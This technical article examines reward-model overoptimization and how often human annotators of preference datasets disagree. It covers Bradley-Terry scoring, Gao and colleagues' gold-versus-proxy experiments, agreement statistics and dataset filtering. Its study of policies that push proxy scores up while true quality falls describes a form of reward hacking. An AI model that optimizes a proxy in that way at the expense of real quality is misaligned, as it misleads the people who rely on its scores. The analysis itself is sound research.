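# Disagreement among equally trusted evaluators and the definition of overoptimization

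## Gold standards, overoptimization and evaluators of equal standing

Overoptimization can occur when people train a system to score well on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they actually want. At first, the system's outputs improve as the score rises, but past some point the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. The term is common in work on language models, where developers train one model to predict which responses people prefer, and then use its predictions as the proxy for training another. Someone still has to judge whether the responses got better or worse. Researchers use the terms "reference" and "gold standard" for the evaluator whose verdict they treat as correct.

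That definition assumes a single reference. In practice, several evaluators are often equally suitable as the reference, and they do not always agree.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at the AI company OpenAI trained language models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit, and paid workers to choose the better of two summaries. One post came from a woman planning her wedding. Her mother had left when she was 14, she dreaded shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law, and she could not get her bridal party together. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party will get things done. This is inaccurate, since she never wrote that she doubted whether to try on dresses. Summary B says only that she expects to cry like a baby and offend her future mother-in-law, which is accurate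 but leaves out most of the post. Four workers chose A and three chose B.

The researchers picked this comparison out of ten disputed ones to show the trade-off, so it is harder than most. But the workers had all completed the same paid training and met the same threshold for agreement with the researchers. Their instructions put the essence of the post first and accuracy third, and said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against the other. If training moved a model from writing summaries like B to writing summaries like A, a worker on one side would say the model had improved and a worker on the other would say it had not.

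### From preference pairs to an optimized policy

Two responses to one prompt, with a judgment of which is better, make a preference pair. A reward model is a model that gives any single response a numerical score, and developers train it on many thousands of such pairs. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on post-training, describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

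P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 95% if its score is higher by 3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, got more pairs from each prompt by having workers rank between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Only differences in score matter, so developers can set the zero point anywhere.

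For the wedding post, if all seven verdicts go into the data, the gap that fits them best is log(4/3), about 0.29 in favour of A. But Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. With one label, the data would record only a win for A or a win for B, depending on which worker got the question. In both cases, the result is a single number per response, and the dissenting workers' verdicts either shrink the gap a little or have no effect on it.

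The policy is the model that writes the responses. Developers can optimize it with reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses that score well. They can also use best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization.

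To compare amounts of optimization, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized policy and the starting one. Draw responses from the optimized policy. For each, take the logarithm of its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The average of those logarithms is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a formula:

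KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy, we rank all the policy's possible responses by proxy score and call a response's place in that ranking u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If no two responses tie, u is uniform for a single draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Eight samples give 1.2 nats, 512 give 5.2, and 60,000 give about 10. Once n is large, each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

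### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen overoptimization with human judges. They optimized policies against an early reward model to varying degrees and asked workers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries in the workers' judgment, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the workers' preferences. Measuring this relationship in detail with people is expensive because each level of optimization requires many labels.

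Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of people. The standard measurement of overoptimization comes from their experiment. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from Ouyang and colleagues as the gold model. They had a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest as a test set. Then they optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimization proceeded.

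The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fits best-of-n well:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and βd² is the damage, which grows with the square of the distance. The gold score peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak, the gold score is back to its starting value, and beyond that the policy scores worse on the gold model than it did with no optimization.

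With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak lies at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or best-of-n with n of roughly 150. Stopping at 150 samples would be right by this gold model's standard. But α and β depend on both the proxy and the gold model, so a second gold model scoring the same responses need not have the same constants or the same peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000. The formula therefore predicted the later part of the curve, which is some reason to trust the fit. For reinforcement learning a different curve fitted better, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). They add that this curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same change in score.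 Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods, though it works well within one method.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score, as opposed to a mere levelling off, mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may reward length without limit, and optimization will find very long answers that are no longer better. Independent noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the expected gold score would still rise by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each point gained on the proxy, which is half a point if the variances are equal. Consistent with the training-data explanation,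 larger proxies had smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

### Where the gold model came from

In this experiment, the researchers chose to define the gold model as correct. That choice makes the measurement possible, and it is a reasonable way to study how a proxy diverges from its reference.

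Ouyang and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model on the judgments of about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used the model's scores to label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, so a small difference in score counted as much as a large one. As a result, the proxies' training data no longer contained the contractors' disagreements. Gao and colleagues also tried labels that sometimes favored the lower-scoring response, but the results were noisier.

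The contractors' instructions also matter. When labelling the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation of the finished models, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers really cared about. A reward model trained on labels made under the second set of instructions would have come from the same company, and possibly the same workers. It would have been at least as good a candidate for the gold standard, and on some prompts it would presumably have preferred the opposite response.

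A riddle in the appendix of the Gao paper illustrates this. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the selected answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it is a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, which looks like a small case of overoptimization. But at n = 30,000 the selected answer is that a pothole is a structural vulnerability that lets water in, and its gold score is 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people who know the riddle would object to that ranking. Single prompts are noisy, as Gao and colleagues point out, and one odd score does not undermine an average over many. Still, the gold model is one more evaluator, and its scores can differ from those of other evaluators. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intended.

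In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup with public models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project as the gold model. They called it a reasonable choice because it was close in size to the earlier gold model and much larger than any of their proxies. Its size is a reason to trust it over a proxy of 44 million parameters, but not over a different model of 7 billion.

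### What equal standing means

Two evaluators have equal standing when the available checks give no reason to rank one above the other. But one of them may well be the better judge, and a new check might show it.

Researchers screen annotators by credentials, past performance and a qualifying test. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, they recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on the hiring platform. Candidates then had to get at least 9 of 10 test comparisons right. Fifty people took the test and 16 joined the project. The test used pairs that were easy to tell apart, which helps catch careless workers but doesn't show who judges close calls better.

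Ouyang and colleagues screened workers partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. On two-way choices, two workers who just meet that cutoff on the same set of items could agree with each other on anywhere from half of the items to all of them, depending on how many of their disagreements with the researchers fall on the same items. The screen also favours people who share the researchers' judgments, and Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their project agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

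To check that expert panelists have equal standing, people mostly look at credentials: whether they have the same degree or licence, comparable experience in the same specialty, and the same materials and scoring rubric. An answer key would allow a stronger check, but people tend to convene panels for questions that have none.

Reward models have equal standing when they share training data, size and instructions and do about equally well on held-out pairs, meaning human judgments that the developers kept out of training. Coste and colleagues provide a very clear example. They trained sets of five reward models on identical data with identical settings and varied only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. There seems to be no good reason to rank those five in advance.

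Held-out accuracy can separate good reward models from bad ones, but it doesn't show whether two equally accurate models agree. Two models that each get 70% of the same test pairs right may fail on the same pairs and agree everywhere, or fail on different pairs and disagree on 60% of the test. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy a proxy for a proxy. The choice of test pairs can also hide disagreement. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, checked AI judges against a "golden set" of pairs on which all three human annotators had agreed. A judge that does badly on this set is probably faulty, but two judges that differ only on pairs the annotators disputed will get the same score, because the set excludes those pairs.

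### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. However, some agreement happens by chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, reports that the researchers agreed with their hired labelers on 46% of summary comparisons, a modest success given that random guessing would have produced 25%. In the two-way comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, guessing produces 50%, so the same 46% would be worse than chance.

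Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would give if each evaluator kept their own overall rates of each verdict but spread the verdicts at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

A kappa (κ) of 0 means agreement at the chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two evaluators agree on 73% of two-way choices, and each picks the first response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46. The pair would also reach 73% agreement if they shared a verdict on 46% of the items and flipped separate coins on the other 54%, because half of the flips, or 27% of all items, would match. For the 2019 project, with 25% as the chance level, 46% agreement gives a kappa of 0.28.

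The figure of 0.46 depends on each evaluator picking each side half the time. Suppose instead that both evaluators mark single responses as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90% of them. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22, compared with 0.46 for 73% agreement on balanced choices. The problem is milder for preference pairs, because researchers can shuffle which response comes first to keep the two verdicts about equally common.

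Cohen's kappa handles two evaluators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha, which has nothing to do with the α in the Gao formula, handles any number of them and tolerates gaps where some evaluators skipped an item. It is defined through disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random. On a graded scale, the analyst can count large differences as worse than small ones. For balanced two-way choices and a large sample, D_e is 0.5. If agreement is 73%, D_o is 0.27 and alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.5 = 0.46, the same as kappa.

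All three statistics need at least two verdicts on the same item. Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to a single worker and drew only about 10 to 20% of each worker's questions from a shared pool.

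## How often annotators agree in preference datasets

When two people compare the same pair of responses and have to pick a winner, they typically agree 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. When they can also call a tie, they give exactly the same verdict less often, only 50 to 60% of the time in several datasets. These figures come from datasets that developers use to train and test reward models, so they measure agreement among the people whose verdicts serve as the reference.

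### Early figures, 2019 to 2023

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* contains some of the first figures on annotator agreement. The researchers and their hired labelers agreed 46% of the time on summaries and only 38% of the time on a sentiment task. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labelers who had trained it. Good results would show that the model had learned what those labelers liked, but not that their judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

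Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap in 2020. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how they gave workers regular feedback and kept a channel open for questions. Their workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and with each other 72%. Chance-corrected agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.28 in the earlier project to 0.54.

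Not every project had that success. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a 2022 project at Anthropic found poor average agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions from 2023, the usually cited figure is 81% agreement between humans, excluding tied votes.

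### Recent datasets

Agreement in newer datasets is not clearly higher. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. MultiPref's creators listed a key assumption that annotators within a group do not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, found that the two annotators with graduate degrees disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons.

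For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two people on each pair. The two chose the same option (first, second or no preference) on 59% of pairs.

In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose one of four labels for every item. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. On average, two annotators agreed on about 57% of items (39.2% plus a third of 52.5%). The paper describes this as a high level of consistency, which is fair compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But if one annotator had supplied all the labels, a second would have chosen a different label for about 43% of items.

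Annotators using a rubric to judge legal answers reached about 80% agreement in *LegalRewardBench* (2026). The agreement check covered about 67 pairs (5% of 1,331), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have the highest agreement figures. *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains ratings of single responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons of the same responses, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 new comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. The kappas for these comparisons are close to 0.9, but only after many disputed judgments were removed.

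The table also includes two studies with unusual designs. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had two groups of annotators judge the same items, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgments of each comparison.

| Dataset or study | Task | Who judged | Judges per item | Answer options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | Summaries | Researchers and hired labelers | 2 compared | Best of four | 46% |
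| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Trained workers | Usually 1, more in a shared pool | Two-way | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following instructions | Screened contractors; unscreened contractors | 2 compared | Ranking | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | Chat questions | Humans | 2 compared | Two-way once ties are left out | 81% |
| *RMB*, 2024 | Helpfulness; harmlessness | Students | 2 compared | Pairwise choice | 70%; 86% |
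| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 | Helpfulness of single responses | About 1,000 annotators | Several | Rating from 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa 0.465 at first, 0.706 after review |
| MultiPref, 2024, in Jha's analysis | General prompts | People with graduate degrees | 2, plus 2 crowdworkers | Five-point, ties allowed | 49.9% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Knowledge, reasoning, tables, mathematics | Trained internal group and external group | 2 groups | Better, same, worse | 70% |
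| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Helpful and harmless chat | Graduate students | 2 | First, second, no preference | 59%, kappa 0.40 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2025 | General prompts | Annotators from a vendor | 3 to 5 | Six-point, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | General, science, code, 13 languages | Annotators from two vendors, many of them specialists | 3 to 5 | Six-point, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
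| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | Open-ended queries | Human annotators | 25 | Strong or weak preference | Reported as entropy |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | Social intelligence | Human annotators | 3 | Four labels | About 57% |
| *LegalRewardBench*, 2026 | Legal answers | Annotators with a rubric | 2 compared | Pairwise choice | About 80% |

The last column is easy to overinterpret. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a model should use what it remembers of a user, two annotators agreed 99.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.000. They differed on only one of 200 items, but nearly all their verdicts fell into the same category, so chance agreement was also 99.5%. Their agreement on the common verdict doesn't show whether they could agree on the exceptions.

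The weighted kappas in the HelpSteer rows penalize each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Two annotators who choose "slightly better" for opposite responses are no further apart than two who pick the same winner but call it "slightly better" and "much better". A weighted kappa can therefore be high even when annotators picked different winners in a fair number of close calls.

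### Two groups judging the same 209 items

Yan and colleagues compared two workforces, while most of these datasets compare individuals within one. Each of their 209 items had a prompt and two responses from Baichuan2-13B. An internal group and an external group each marked the first response as better than, as good as, or worse than the second.

The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not, so most of the disagreement here was about whether there was a difference worth reporting. For better-or-worse verdicts alone, the paper reports that 77% were consistent and 6.5% were opposite. These figures do not add up to 100%, so the set must still contain items that one of the groups marked "same". Where both groups named a winner, they named the same one about 92% of the time (77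 out of 83.5).

The groups were not quite of equal standing. The internal annotators were highly educated and had gone through several rounds of annotation training, while the external annotators came from the general public. Such differences give a reason to prefer one evaluator over another, and Yan and colleagues call the internal annotators the "Expert Group". But they mention no expertise in particular subjects, and the comparison had no answer key to show whether the internal group was right more often. Training may have made the internal annotators more accurate, or just better at following the company's guidelines.

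Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as an annotator. On 85 items, it matched the internal group 64% of the time and the external group 44% of the time. They compared the 64% with the 70% and took the lower figure as a sign that AI annotators are less consistent with experts. But they had picked the 85 items with a focus on cases where the two human groups disagreed, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

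### Twenty-five judgments per comparison

With three annotators per item, it is hard to tell whether annotators in general are evenly split or mostly agree. If half of all annotators would choose each response, three of them will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Jiang and colleagues collected enough judgments to avoid this problem.

They began with real queries to a chatbot and used GPT-4o to separate those with a single right answer from open-ended ones, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They kept 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 with a single right answer. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they chose 10 pairs of responses and had 25 people judge every pair, for a total of 12,500 preference judgments. They also collected 18,750 ratings of single responses on a five-point scale, again from 25 people per response.

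Jiang and colleagues measure disagreement by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of annotators who chose each option. Entropy is 0 if everyone chose the same option and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. With more than two options, it can exceed 1 bit. A split of 24 to 1 gives 0.24 bits, and 13 to 12 gives almost exactly 1 bit.

The entropies were mostly high, and on some pairs the annotators were split almost evenly across all the options. This is good evidence that many open-ended comparisons have no clear majority verdict, although entropy is an imperfect measure of disagreement about which response is better. If strong and weak preferences count as separate options, entropy also rises when annotators agree on the better response but disagree about how much better it is.

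Reward models' and AI judges' scores for these responses correlated less with average human ratings where annotators disagreed most. The correlation was also lower among responses that people rated about equally. Even a good model would show some of that second drop, because the human ratings of those responses vary less.

### Ties and answer formats

A tie option gives annotators one more way to differ, but it also lets them avoid choosing opposite winners when the difference between responses is trivial. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators agreed 59% of the time if only identical choices counted as agreement, and 81% if "no preference" counted as agreeing with any choice. They chose opposite winners in the other 19% of cases.

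Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, one annotator never called a tie and another called one on 25.7% of comparisons. Two such annotators could agree on every pair of images that neither calls a tie and still have a mediocre agreement rate.

Ties also cause trouble when researchers combine verdicts. Jha measured how often MultiPref's graduates and crowdworkers favored opposite responses. Each group had two members per comparison, so he needed a rule for cases where the two disagreed. If a split counts as a tie, the groups favor opposite responses on 2.5% of comparisons. If a split goes to the first response whenever either member chose it, the figure is 29.8%. Jha prefers a third figure, 9.2%, from the 2,885 comparisons on which both groups were internally unanimous. The 2.5% and 9.2% figures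 are based on the same 265 or so disagreements, because when splits count as ties, only unanimous groups can favor opposite responses. The first percentage is out of all 10,461 comparisons, and the second is out of the 2,885.

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, following Anthropic's 2022 project and Meta's Llama 2, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators showed a consistent preference on 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had received the same helpfulness rating, which gives some support to this decision. On the other pairs with equal ratings, forcing a choice did not uncover a shared preference. AI judges can also be inconsistent when forced to choose. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two of them closely matched responses 50 times over, and on average 13.6% of their forced choices went against their own majority verdict,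 although the scores they gave the two responses barely differed.

Evidence is mixed on whether people agree more when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time, as developers often assume. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found higher correlations between each annotator's ranking and the consensus for comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than for ratings (0.71 to 0.87). Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same chat responses in both formats and found hardly any difference in agreement, with kappas of 0.40 for direct preferences and 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings.

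But the format did change which items people disagreed about. The sets of items with large disagreements in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. An annotator's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, about as often as it matched another person's choice.

### Close pairs, instructions and selection

Agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. Gooding and Mansoor give two examples from the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. In one, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US, and 22 annotators split 11 to 11. In the other, one summary makes it clear that a woman's boyfriend is separated from his wife but still lives with her, while the other summary is garbled. All 22 annotators chose the clear one. Even the researchers on the Stiennon project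 agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest kind of comparison and about 80% on the easiest.

Jha's results seem to contradict this. He sorted MultiPref comparisons by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses, and the graduates and crowdworkers disagreed about equally often in the third with the smallest gap (48.1%) and the third with the largest (51.4%). This is probably because he measured the average gap between models, and a much better model can still write a response that is only slightly better, or even worse, on a given prompt.

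Agreement also depends on the instructions and criteria. The students who labeled *RMB* agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since a request for something dangerous often gets one refusal and one compliant answer. When the researchers working with Stiennon discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, but after discussion they were no longer independent judges.

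Vendors may give annotators different habits. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another mostly gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to be decisive, but the second vendor's prompts were also different and perhaps easier.

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had passed their screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened set from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. The two sets may not have judged equally difficult comparisons, so this does not show that screening lowers agreement. But it makes it hard to attribute most of the disagreement to workers whom a screening test would have excluded.

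### Filtering before release

*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows that the published agreement figure can depend heavily on how the judgments are processed before release. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The weighted kappa of the raw judgments was 0.489.

They then kept only the three most similar judgments of each comparison, and dropped the comparison if those three still spanned more than two points. For example, judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so that comparison was dropped. This step removed 10% of comparisons and raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of remaining comparisons whose average rounded to zero, usually because annotators had narrowly disagreed about the winner, which raised kappa to 0.878.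 About 70% of the comparisons remained after both steps.

The first step can remove real disagreement as well as stray mistakes. Suppose five annotators answer −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The three most similar judgments are 1, 1 and 2, so the released data omits the two annotators who preferred the first response and shows three who agree that the second is better. Any comparison with five usable judgments passes the test, even if the annotators answer at random, because at least three must favor the same response, and three judgments on the same side of this scale span at most two points.

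To their credit, Wang and colleagues report the raw figure alongside the filtered ones. They filtered for a sensible reason, to avoid training a reward model on comparisons where nobody could say with confidence which response was better. But the filtered figure can mislead when it is cited without saying which comparisons it covers. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper lists a kappa of 0.878 for the older dataset next to a count of 9,125 comparisons, although the older paper gives that kappa for the 7,118 left after the final step. The new dataset's 0.890 includes comparisons that average to zero, so the comparable figure for the older dataset is 0.843. Neither figure estimates how often two of the original annotators would have agreed.

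Other datasets follow the same pattern. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised their weighted kappa for preferences from 0.43 to 0.72 by removing the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. They take this as a sign of good data, but removing the pairs with the largest disagreements would raise kappa in almost any dataset. For *HelpSteer2*, the vendor had at least two people review each annotation, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The reviewers may have corrected real errors or imposed a single interpretation of the guidelines.

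It is also unclear whether filtering produces better reward models. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The set with the least agreement produced the worst model, but a set with the full range of agreement produced a more accurate model than the set with the most unanimous comparisons, and the most accurate overall. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter out doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate.

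Averages can hide disagreement without anyone removing data. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref separately by the graduates' and the crowdworkers' verdicts and got the same order, which he warns was partly luck. When he resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of the resamples, and he estimates that a ranking of ten models would change 86% of the time. That estimate assumes that changing annotators affects each model independently, and six models are too few to test that assumption well.

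### How much disagreement, and why

This is strong evidence that disagreement is common. It persists among trained workers, people with graduate degrees and the researchers who wrote the instructions, and it appears in datasets from many organizations over seven years. The amount of disagreement is much less certain, because it depends on how ties are handled, which pairs are compared and what is filtered out.

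The rates cannot show why people disagree. *LegalRewardBench* has a higher rate than *SocialArena*, but the two differ in subject, rubric and number of labels, and any of these could be responsible. Even on a single item, the 11 to 11 split over the road-trip summaries could come from 22 people who had no real preference and picked at random, or from two groups with stable, opposite preferences.

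To tell these apart, researchers have to ask the same people again. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices (34 of 46) and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones (17 of 29), but with so few comparisons, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

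## Whether annotator disagreement is error or real difference

The researchers working with Stiennon agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. At least two very different situations could produce that figure.

An agreement rate of 73% can result from either annotator error or real differences in preference. Suppose one response in each pair is truly better, and each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes a mistake, but on each pair 84% of people firmly prefer one response and 16% firmly prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree when both belong to the majority or both to the minority, which also happens 73% of the time.

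Adding annotators would not show whether the disagreement is error or real difference, because with 25 judgments per pair the average vote would be 21 to 4 in both cases. But the consequences for overoptimization are different. If the disagreement is error, the majority of a panel of five picks the better response 97% of the time, and a larger panel is an even better reference. If people really differ, a larger panel only measures the size of the majority more precisely. And if the same people are in the minority each time, optimization could keep improving a system's outputs for 84% of people while making them worse for the other 16%.

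Asking the same person twice does separate the two situations. If annotators make independent errors, a person's second answer matches their first only 73% of the time. If they have firm preferences, it always matches. Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a particular person picks the first response of a pair. Their chance of giving the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over people and subtracting the agreement rate between different people gives

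self-agreement − agreement between people = 2·Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q from person to person. If everyone has the same q, the difference is zero. With firm preferences split 84 to 16, Var(q) is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, and twice that is the 27-point gap between 73% and 100%.

The formula requires both the rate at which people repeat their own choices and the rate at which different people agree, measured on the same comparisons. In the small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices 68% of the time. If that rate held in a dataset where different people agree about 70% of the time, almost none of the disagreement would come from stable differences between them. But nobody knows whether the annotators of the larger datasets would have repeated their own choices more often.

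A good repeat test can only distinguish stable answers from unstable ones. An annotator who believes a false claim will probably make the same mistake twice. An annotator who picks one response over another 84% of the time may have a weak preference, with neither response being better.

### Looking for causes in the disputed pairs

Researchers can also read the disputed pairs and work out why people might have disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, after obtaining the individual judgments that the public versions had combined. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Across all pairs, the weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389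 for HelpSteer2.

They developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently labeled another 50 pairs from each. A pair could be labeled with several causes, so the shares below add up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
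| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% | A question about physically disciplining a pet |
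| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% | An arithmetic question in garbled spelling |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A mathematics answer that names the wrong algorithm |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than annotator error.

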